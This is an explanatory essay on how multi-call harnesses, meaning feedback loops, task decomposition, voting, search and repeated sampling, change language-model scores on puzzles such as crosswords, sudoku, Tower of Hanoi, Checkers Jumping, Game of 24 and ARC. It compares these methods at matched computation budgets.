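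Waugh's pencil-puzzle loop uses rule checks, lets the model start the puzzle over, and sets no limit on mistakes. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 30 more of the 84 puzzles in this loop than in a single call. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a reasoning stage, gained much less, going from 24 to 28 out of 84.

The 30 extra puzzles GPT-5.2 solved can't all be attributed to the checks. On the full set of 300 puzzles, 35% of its single-call requests at that setting failed before returning anything, most of them after two to three hours. Waugh suspects a time limit on the server. The failed requests count as unsolved, and about two in five of the answers it did return were correct. A loop breaks the work into shorter requests, which might avoid some of these failures, although 28% to 40% of GPT-5.2's loop attempts also had errors of this kind.

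On a smaller set of 30 puzzles, Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved none in a single call and nine in the loop. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off solved none, even in the loop. Both models had the same feedback available, so its value depends heavily on how well a model can use it. The loop also gives a model without a reasoning stage many more chances to write out its working, which could account for much of Opus 4.6's improvement.

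Some feedback falls between a rule check and an answer key. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) describes a loop in which a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying as many rules as possible, guides a model that reads the puzzle as an image. The solver works from the rules and needs no stored solution, but it can solve every sudoku in the test within a few seconds. Feedback that uses those solutions could reveal as much as an answer key. Reporting what the messages contain is therefore more informative than choosing a label for the feedback. The loop allows any number of mistakes for up to 30 minutes, but stops if the model proposes the same wrong placement ten times.

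### Crossing letters

A system solving a crossword can check its answers against one another. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, in a loop on 100 Monday crosswords from the *New York Times*, which are easier than those later in the week.

The model first answers every clue separately. Ordinary code then compares the answers where they cross and keeps the largest connected set whose letters agree. The next round of prompts includes these letters. For instance, a four-letter answer whose second letter is T and fourth is P appears as "_ T _ P". The model answers the open clues again, the code removes whatever no longer fits, and the process repeats until the grid is full or the budget runs out.

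The share of clues that GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly rose from 43.5% to 89.6%. The system filled 48 of the 100 grids without a wrong letter. Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, improved from 22.3% to 59.4% but didn't complete any grid without an error.

None of this used the solution. Agreement between crossing words is good evidence that they are correct, since an answer has to match both its clue and its neighbours. It is not proof, because two wrong answers can share a letter, and the code sometimes discards a correct answer that happens to be isolated. The number of squares also helps, because it immediately exposes answers of the wrong length. These made up 16.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers when it answered *Times* clues separately.

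The improvement includes the effect of repeated attempts, since the model gets several tries at a clue. Another experiment by Saha and colleagues shows more clearly what the letters contribute, although these letters came from the answer key. On a broader sample of *Times* clues, GPT-4 Turbo got 41.2% right with no letters, 60.0% with a quarter of the letters and 75.8% with half of them. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, stayed between 10% and 12% throughout. As with the pencil puzzles, the weaker model benefited little from the additional information.

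An answer key can make a puzzle easier even if the model never sees a hint. An earlier crossword system, from 2022, used the true answers to remove the parts of the grid for which it had found no suitable candidates, and reached 26% on the rest. A description of the prompts alone wouldn't reveal this use of the answer key.

### Self-correction with and without the key

A model that could reliably find its own mistakes would need less outside feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early test of this. The researchers asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then improve it, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. In the other, the model had to judge for itself whether its answer was right.

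GPT-3.5 initially scored 75.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. Its score rose to 84.3% when the answer key was used to decide when to stop revising, and fell slightly to 74.7% without the key. The difference was much larger on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The score there rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 41.8% without it because the model changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

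Random guessing could produce most of the gain with the answer key. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different guesses from the remaining four will include the right one half the time. That would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, only 1.8 points below GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran a similar comparison in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. They gave GPT-4 arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning problems, whose answers a program can check against the rules. GPT-4's performance improved considerably when such a program checked its answers, and often got worse when GPT-4 criticised its own answers. Detailed criticism from the program made little difference. Asking again after each rejection, without any criticism, kept most of the benefit, so the gain came mainly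 from more attempts and a reliable way of knowing when to stop.

Later results are more mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models handled the same planted error in a user's message and in their own earlier output. On average, fourteen models without a reasoning stage failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures, which suggests that the models could often have corrected themselves but didn't.

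Reasoning models now do some of this within a single call, though earlier ones struggled to do it on sudoku. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) tested reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten puzzles, and none produced a correct solution. The models followed solving strategies step by step but did not go back and revise wrong inferences. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 could solve 5 of the 15 sudokus in Waugh's collection. Huang and colleagues' result therefore applies to models from 2023, and the "yet" in their title allows for later improvement. A reliable outside check still helps, as the pencil puzzles show, but models can now sometimes recover from mistakes without one.

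### Is it fair to give a model feedback?

One objection to multi-call scores is that the model gets help from an answer key. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so a score that depends on one may overstate how well the model could do on them.

Human players of Connections get the same help from the newspaper's game, plus the "One away!" hint that Doyle's loop leaves out. So a test of how well a model plays Connections should follow the game's rules.

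How much feedback and permitted mistakes help also depends on the puzzle. On a question with five options, four retries with feedback guarantee a perfect score. In Connections, a player who guesses blindly has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of finishing before the fourth mistake. The three permitted mistakes do almost nothing for such a player, though they can rescue one who is usually right. So the reply seems convincing for Connections under the newspaper's limit, but it gets weaker as the number of permitted mistakes grows or the number of possible answers shrinks.

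Human and model scores are comparable only when people and models played under similar feedback rules. Samadarshi and colleagues gave their expert players no feedback, so those results should be compared with a model's single-call score. A model's solved rate in the loop should be compared with the solved rate of people who play the same puzzles in the newspaper's app. A perfect game in the loop is close to a correct single submission, though the loop's rules are slightly more lenient.

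A person solving a sudoku with a pencil usually gets no feedback from an answer key and can erase as many digits as they like. Sudoku-Bench's loop is stricter because the first wrong digit is final, though the model can revise its choice any number of times before committing. Waugh's loop allows corrections, as pencil and paper does, but it also identifies broken rules, which a person has to find alone. Waugh didn't test any people, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5.2's 56%. A fair one would have to come from solvers who could use the same checker.

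## Splitting a task into steps

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and giving each one to its own model call. The Connections and pencil-puzzle loops did this too, but they also gave the model feedback on whether a guess was right or a move broke a rule. Decomposition alone provides no such feedback. The program puts the model's answer to one subtask into the prompt for the next, so the next call starts from any mistake in that answer.

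The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of disks and pegs, suits this kind of test because each move is a natural subtask. With ten disks, the model in a single-call test must list all 1,023 moves in one response. In a decomposed test, the model receives the current position in each of 1,023 calls and returns one move and the resulting position.

### Why long answers fail

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer. The chance of getting t steps right is then pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

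H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of 1,023 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 36% |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | 90% |

Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore produce large improvements in the length of task a model can finish.

Splitting a task into steps doesn't by itself make failure less likely. A thousand calls that are each right 99% of the time are as likely to fail as one call that makes a thousand moves with the same accuracy. Splitting helps only if each step is more accurate in a fresh call, or if it lets the program check or repeat individual steps.

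There is good evidence that earlier text can make later steps less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning. Most models got almost every first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The models in this test answered without writing out any working.

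Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. To test whether the length of the text or the mistakes in it caused this, the researchers rewrote the history. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. When they planted errors instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they planted more. They call this self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so earlier mistakes make another more likely. Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem.

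Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Avoiding earlier mistakes in a conversation is therefore a weaker reason to use fresh calls with reasoning models. However, the experiment didn't test mistakes that a model makes in its hidden reasoning and then builds on within the same call.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another way in which length could do harm. At each step of a repetitive task, the model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones. They suggest that small inaccuracies in this selection accumulate over the text, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Because the inaccuracies are correlated, accuracy stays high for a while and then drops steeply. Their formula has two adjustable numbers,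 a noise rate r and the number q of plausible directions in which an answer can go wrong. If q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Consider a model that completes 100 steps without error half the time. The two accounts then make quite different predictions for other lengths:

| Arrangement | Independent errors | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps in one call | 71% | 94% |
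| 100 steps in one call | 50% | 50% |
| 200 steps in one call | 25% | 16% |
| 200 steps in four fresh calls | 25% | 77% |

If errors accumulate, fresh calls remove the built-up noise and raise the success rate from 16% to 77%, but they don't help if errors are independent. The real benefit could be smaller, since Raju and Netrapalli found that a weaker correlation fits their data about as well. The formula closely fitted most of their eight tasks across three models, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until they made the model follow one fixed method.

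### The Apple study and its critics

The Tower of Hanoi became a prominent test of language models in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published their puzzle study. They asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, for complete solutions in a single call. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks and solved almost nothing beyond that.

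Shojaee and colleagues reported two further results that suggested the failures were more than slips in a long list. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed generalisable problem-solving abilities and had trouble carrying out logical steps.

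The first serious reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and argued that the experiment had measured whether the models would write out long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded that the failures began well before that, but suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, and cited one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

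That explanation doesn't fit the errors very well, because the models made mistakes long before they had any reason to cut the list short. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. With ten disks, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the results either. If the first error usually came around move 40 whatever the size of the puzzle, Claude would solve the 31-move puzzle only about 60% of the time, but it almost always solved it. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so even its early moves were less reliable on larger puzzles.

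Lawsen was right about another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had counted failures on those versions against the models. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those versions, but noted that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair version takes only 11 moves to solve.

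Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few preliminary trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Their objection is fair if the program is taken as evidence that a model can discover a method. But a model that can write the program has some usable form of the plan, which makes it more likely that the failures come from carrying out the plan.

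Supplying the algorithm did not help, which also suggests that the models didn't fail for lack of a plan. Raju and Netrapalli repeated this test more strictly. They gave the models a rule that determines each move from its number in the sequence, and they shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. They asked for only the first c moves with ten disks. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted their formula for accumulating errors.

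Sinha and colleagues describe the original failures as errors of execution, not reasoning, while Shojaee and colleagues count the ability to follow a procedure reliably as part of reasoning. The experiments can't settle what "reasoning" means, but they do support the practical prediction that shorter calls should help if long execution is the problem.

### Shorter calls that didn't help

Two studies from 2025 tested this prediction on the Tower of Hanoi, and in both of them the models still failed.

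In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves per call, with each call starting from the position the last one had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks, much as it might have in a single call. They also had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory of the moves. This version began to struggle at four disks. The copies rarely broke a rule but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

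In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 for only one move per call. Their program blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after every legal one, so the set-up added a little feedback to the decomposition. The models failed on smaller puzzles than they did in a single call. They got stuck in loops, and when they returned to a position, they often repeated the moves they had made from it the first time.

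Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact size at which each model failed means little. The models plausibly looped because the program kept the full history of moves in the prompt, which gave them a growing record of their own unproductive behaviour to continue. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they planted mistakes.

The history can't explain the result for Gemini, because each of its calls started from a position. The likelier problem is that splitting the task, while it shortened each answer, made the model find its place in the plan in every call. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reused the Apple study's prompts with minor changes, and the standard version of those prompts states the rules and the goal but no strategy. In a single call, a model can work out the recursive solution once and then follow it. In a new call that begins at move 90, it has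 to work out the next move from the arrangement of the disks, and several legal moves may look equally sensible.

### A million moves without an error

MAKER, a system that Cognizant AI Lab released in November 2025, removes both problems. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

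Each call handles one move. The prompt contains a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the program copies into the next prompt. The puzzle has a well-known strategy that needs only this information, so the model never has to work out where it is in the plan. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

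An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still ruin a run of a million moves almost immediately. MAKER therefore samples several responses for each move and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. If k is 3, MAKER accepts an answer that leads 3 to 0 or 4 to 1, but keeps sampling at 3 to 1.

To see what this achieves, suppose that only two answers compete, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the original is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

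p_step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of s steps with m steps in each call, Meyerson and colleagues derive the chance that every vote goes the right way:

p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s/m)

With 20 disks, one move per call and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 (accept the first response) | practically zero |
| 2 | about 35% |
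| 3 | about 99.9% |

The first row shows decomposition without voting. Even with a fresh call for each move, a supplied strategy and 99.9% accuracy per move, the model has no realistic chance of success. Decomposition makes voting possible because two responses to a one-move question can easily agree. Voting over whole answers would not work here, since a correct list of a million moves would practically never appear.

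The formula gives less reason to go all the way down to one move per call. It implies that the cost of reaching a given chance of success grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1). At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 moves per call would cost only about 10% more than one move per call, but 1,000 would cost 2.7 times as much and 10,000 about 22,000 times as much. These estimates assume that accuracy per move stays the same in longer calls, and the evidence on long answers gives good reason to doubt that. They also ignore the cost of resending the strategy with every prompt, which longer calls would reduce.

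Voting works only if the samples don't keep repeating the same wrong answer, so MAKER discards any response that is too long or badly formatted and samples a new one. Meyerson and colleagues call these signs red flags, and spotting them doesn't require knowing the right answer. In their data, responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Apparently, a model that gives a long response to such a simple question has usually become confused.

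The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning stage. In an earlier trial on a sample of moves, o3-mini, a reasoning model, had made fewer errors per move, but gpt-4.1-mini would be much cheaper for the whole job. With k set to 3, the run required at least 3.1 million calls. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Some of the formula's assumptions held only approximately. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one move in the whole run. Before strict filtering, this happened far more often. Discarding the flagged responses made it rarer, but one move still needed 18 rounds of sampling, which would practically never happen at a uniform error rate of 1 in 1,000. A few positions were evidently much harder for the model than the rest, but on this puzzle there were too few of them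 to matter.

### When the same step fails every time

Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, has more of these hard positions. A single row of squares holds n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The aim is to swap the two sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so a puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour takes only 195.

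In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested several ways of dividing this puzzle, using newer models than the Apple study. As with MAKER, every prompt contained a strategy for solving it. In the "single steps" condition, each call received only the current board and returned one move and the new board. The "voting" condition added MAKER's voting rule with a required lead of three, but not its red flags. They ran each condition 50 times. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini both used low reasoning effort.

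| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | Single steps | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
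| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The first row shows that the errors aren't spread evenly across moves. If they were, o4-mini's 14% success over 143 moves would mean it got 98.6% of individual moves right, and voting would raise its success to more than 99.9%, but the observed figure was 76%. Solution length doesn't explain the failures either, because GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of the puzzles with 16 checkers per colour and none with 15.

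Pushkin and Abbé sampled each move many times and found that most had almost no errors, while a few went wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors more likely on those few moves. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and under 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

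The next call can't correct the error because it receives only the faulty position, not the earlier board, and treats that position as the real one. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

On the hard moves, the models usually chose the right move but then wrote the new board incorrectly. For example, o4-mini tended to drop one R from a long row of identical Rs, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares, but they didn't test this. A program that applied the model's chosen move to the board would presumably avoid these errors too. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the harness's notation and from having to copy the board, not from the puzzle. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so votes from several models might help where more votes from one model don't.

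Their own system, LEAD, lets the model look beyond a single move when there is a sign of trouble:

1. The program asks for the next move in several separate calls. If they all agree, it accepts the answer.
2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves in one call, starting from the current board. It also asks for eight moves starting from the previous board.
3. It throws out any sequence that contradicts the moves it has already accepted.
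4. It takes the answer for the current move from each remaining sequence, and keeps sampling until one answer leads by three votes.

Starting a call before a hard move can make a model more likely to get that move right. With 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when the call began at that move, 74% when it began one move earlier and 100% when it began two moves earlier. With 13 checkers per colour, o4-mini's success fell from 76% to zero when Pushkin and Abbé stopped LEAD from combining sequences with different starting points.

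On puzzles with 14 checkers per colour, Qwen did worse with LEAD than with plain voting, solving 84% rather than all of them. LEAD's first stage can also fail if all the calls agree on a wrong answer. To avoid this, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first-stage answers to 70 for the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen, so those two scores come from a modified system. LEAD also used more tokens than voting, nearly five times as many for o4-mini with 13 checkers per colour and about 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 with 17.

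A much simpler method, which Pushkin and Abbé call iterative restart, also beat single steps for GPT-5.2 on the larger puzzles, although single steps were generally the best of their basic methods. In iterative restart, the model makes as many moves as it can from the current board, and a new call continues from where it stopped. When GPT-5.2 got the first move of a call right, it usually got the following moves right too, including moves that it got wrong when a call began with them.

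Earlier text can therefore help as well as mislead. In Doyle's results for Connections puzzle #410, o1-preview did better with a single call than with the loop, which may be a milder case of the same effect. The best step size depends on the model and the task, and one move per call is only the extreme option.

### Carrying out a plan and finding one

MAKER's million moves are strong evidence that a small model can execute a plan reliably when a program supplies the plan, fixes the size of the steps and corrects occasional errors by voting. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately did not test whether gpt-4.1-mini could plan the task, because they wanted to study execution alone.

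For the Tower of Hanoi, this omission probably matters little. The prompt contained the strategy that language models most often suggested when they weren't given one, and Lawsen's test suggests that the stronger models of 2025 could already write the solution as a program. But the puzzle is famous, and its steps are obvious. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER assumes someone knows in advance where each step begins and ends, which is unrealistic for much practical work. Meyerson and colleagues also say that finding good steps automatically is an open problem.

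Knowing the strategy also made it easier to choose k. Because the researchers knew the right move for every position, they could measure each model's error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. On a problem with no known solution, it would be harder to tell whether three votes are enough, or whether the model is consistently wrong at some steps.

Carrying out each step correctly doesn't help if the plan is wrong. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives an example from a search system in which one model breaks a question into parts and a second, small model looks up the answers. The system had to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, an earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner, it looked up his father, then his father's mother, and got the right answer. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the planner, it started by looking up his mother. The same small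 model did the searching in both cases and followed its instructions correctly.

Many puzzles that language models find difficult are closer to this second kind of problem. In a sudoku the main obstacle is often the break-in, and in Connections it is an obscure link between words. Asking for one digit or one group at a time shortens each answer, but the hardest part of the puzzle may still fall within a single step.

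## Many samples at equal cost

When a program can't make the hardest step of a puzzle any smaller, it can still have the model attempt that step many times. Most multi-call systems do this in some form, so they usually use more computation than a single call. Doyle's Actor system, for example, scores higher on Connections, but part of that gain may come from its extra calls rather than from how it arranges them. Researchers can test this by giving the simple method the same amount of computation and measuring how much of the gain remains.

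### Producing a right answer and choosing it

Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle with probability p, and a program samples k independent answers. Each answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the chance that at least one is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.3 and k is 4, this comes to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

A system that has to submit a single answer can't expect to score 76%, because it has to choose among four candidates without a way to identify the correct one. If it picks at random, its expected score is 30%. Pass@k is the score of a system that always picks a correct answer when the k samples include one. It equals the real score when the rules allow k submissions. ARC, a set of grid puzzles, allows two.

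Two methods of choosing an answer are common. In a majority vote, often called self-consistency, the program submits the most frequent answer. In the other method, the program tests each candidate with a checker and submits one that passes. With a perfect checker, the program scores the full 76%. Such a checker exists for Sudoku, but for Connections the only one is the answer key.

Votes on whole answers, like votes on single moves, can fail when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. But if the wrong answers vary widely, the right answer can win a vote over many samples with only 30% of them.

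The formula applies to one puzzle at a time. An average of 30% could mean a 30% chance on every puzzle, which gives a pass@4 of 76%, or certain success on three puzzles in ten and no chance on the rest, which gives 30%. Evaluators therefore estimate pass@k separately for each puzzle. They draw n samples, count the c right ones, and work out what share of the possible sets of k samples contains a right one:

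1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three right answers in ten samples, 35 of the 210 possible sets of four contain no right answer, so the estimate is 83%. Putting 3/10 into the simpler formula gives 76%, and this shortcut underestimates on average.

### More votes, lower scores

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that adding votes can first raise a score and then lower it. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions, including 500 claims to fact-check, and varied the number of votes from 2 to 1,000. With more votes, the model's most frequent answer to a question became nearly certain to win. That answer was right for one claim, where the model chose it 67% of the time, but wrong for another, where the model chose it 56% of the time and the right answer 34% of the time.

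Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the others. A single call scores 71.5%, a majority vote of three calls scores 76.3%, and a vote of seven scores 77.8%. Beyond seven, adding votes loses more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones, and the score falls towards 70%, slightly below the single-call score.

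Chen and colleagues could predict the best number of votes from a small sample, but only from questions whose answers they already had.

### Tree of Thoughts on Game of 24

In Game of 24, the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used 100 fairly hard examples to show how much a search program could improve the performance of GPT-4, then the strongest model available.

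Their program asks the model for possible first operations and the numbers each would leave. The model then rates three times whether each result can be turned into 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the best five and repeats the process until one number remains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this takes about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and four model calls for each, or roughly 280 calls.

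GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with one chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. The other rows of this table make a fairer comparison:

| Method | Samples or calls per puzzle | Tokens generated | Cost per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, majority vote | 100 | 6,700 | $0.47 | 9% |
| Chain of thought, any sample right | 100 | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts | about 280 | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% |

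The score is 9% when the system must choose one answer from its samples, and 49% when it only has to produce a correct answer among them. A simple system could achieve the 49% in this game, because ordinary code can check whether an expression uses the four numbers and equals 24. The search therefore adds about 25 points, not 70, when the amount of generated text is similar.

The puzzles also varied widely in difficulty. If every sample had a 4% chance of solving each puzzle, 100 samples would have solved 98% of them rather than 49%.

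Even the 25-point gain doesn't hold for every model. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared Tree of Thoughts with majority voting at matched budgets. With GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts won easily because voting stopped improving early, but with GPT-3.5 it did considerably worse than voting.

The search also needs a model that can suggest good steps. Wang and colleagues got 76% when GPT-4 both suggested and rated the steps, at a cost of $159.87 for the 100 puzzles. When GPT-3.5 rated the steps instead, the score fell only to 72%, and the cost fell to $33.53. When GPT-3.5 suggested the steps and GPT-4 rated them, the score was 38%.

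All these results come from 2023 models without a reasoning stage, so GPT-4's 4% score is a poor guide to what current models can do in a single call.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who created the test, says GPT-4o scored only 5% on the original version, ARC-AGI-1 (quoted in Willison, 2024).

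Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, raised this to 50% on 100 public test puzzles by having the same model write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle:

1. GPT-4o writes about 5,000 programs, each an attempt to express the rule in code.
2. The harness runs them on the example grids and picks the 12 most promising.
3. GPT-4o sees what those 12 got wrong and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
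4. The harness keeps the programs that reproduce every example, and they vote on the answer for the new grid. Greenblatt's test allowed three submissions. With two, the score was 48%.

A program can be checked against the example grids without an answer key. But a program can fit three examples by following the wrong rule, so the last step still needs a vote.

Sampling more programs raised the score slowly, by about 3 percentage points per doubling. The correction step, which used about 3,000 calls with feedback from the examples, raised it from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% with fresh samples alone would have taken about 100,000 programs in total, some 95,000 more than were sampled before the correction step.

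Greenblatt spent around $40,000 on the project, mostly on model calls. The final runs covered 200 puzzles, so the cost was at most about $200 per puzzle, including all the earlier experiments.

Other systems soon reached similar or higher scores for less:

| System | Work or cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | not given | 5% |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program | about 8,000 programs, at most $200 | 50% (public) |
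| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | not given | 14% (semi-private) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Berman's program | up to 500 programs | 53.6% (semi-private) |
| o1-preview alone | not given | 21% (public) |
| o3 | about $17 | 82.8% (public) |
| Small model trained for ARC | about $0.02 | 71.6% (public) |

The public and semi-private scores come from different puzzles, so they aren't directly comparable. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, reported the two Claude results. Jeremy Berman's program resembled Greenblatt's, but it generated new programs from the best earlier ones over several rounds.

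The small model comes from *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025). The system collects every answer to which the model gives a high enough probability. It then rotates, reflects and recolours the puzzle and picks the answer that remains likely in all the versions. This helps because a wrong answer that gets a high probability in one version often gets a low one in another. The 2 cents covers running the system but not training it.

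By the end of 2025, models on their own were also making progress on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. ARC Prize's summary of that year lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle with a program that repeatedly refined answers from Gemini 3 Pro. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the low-cost competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Poetiq's system used a different model from the Claude entry and cost nearly 14 times as much per puzzle, so we can't credit its lead to its design without knowing how either model would score with $30 of plain samples per puzzle. Several stronger models have come out since.

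### Giving the simple method the same budget

Wang and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They allowed each method about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Majority voting used 20 independent samples. In the debate system, six copies of the model answered and then discussed their answers over three rounds, using 18 calls. Reflexion, in which the model criticises its own attempt and tries again, used 19 calls.

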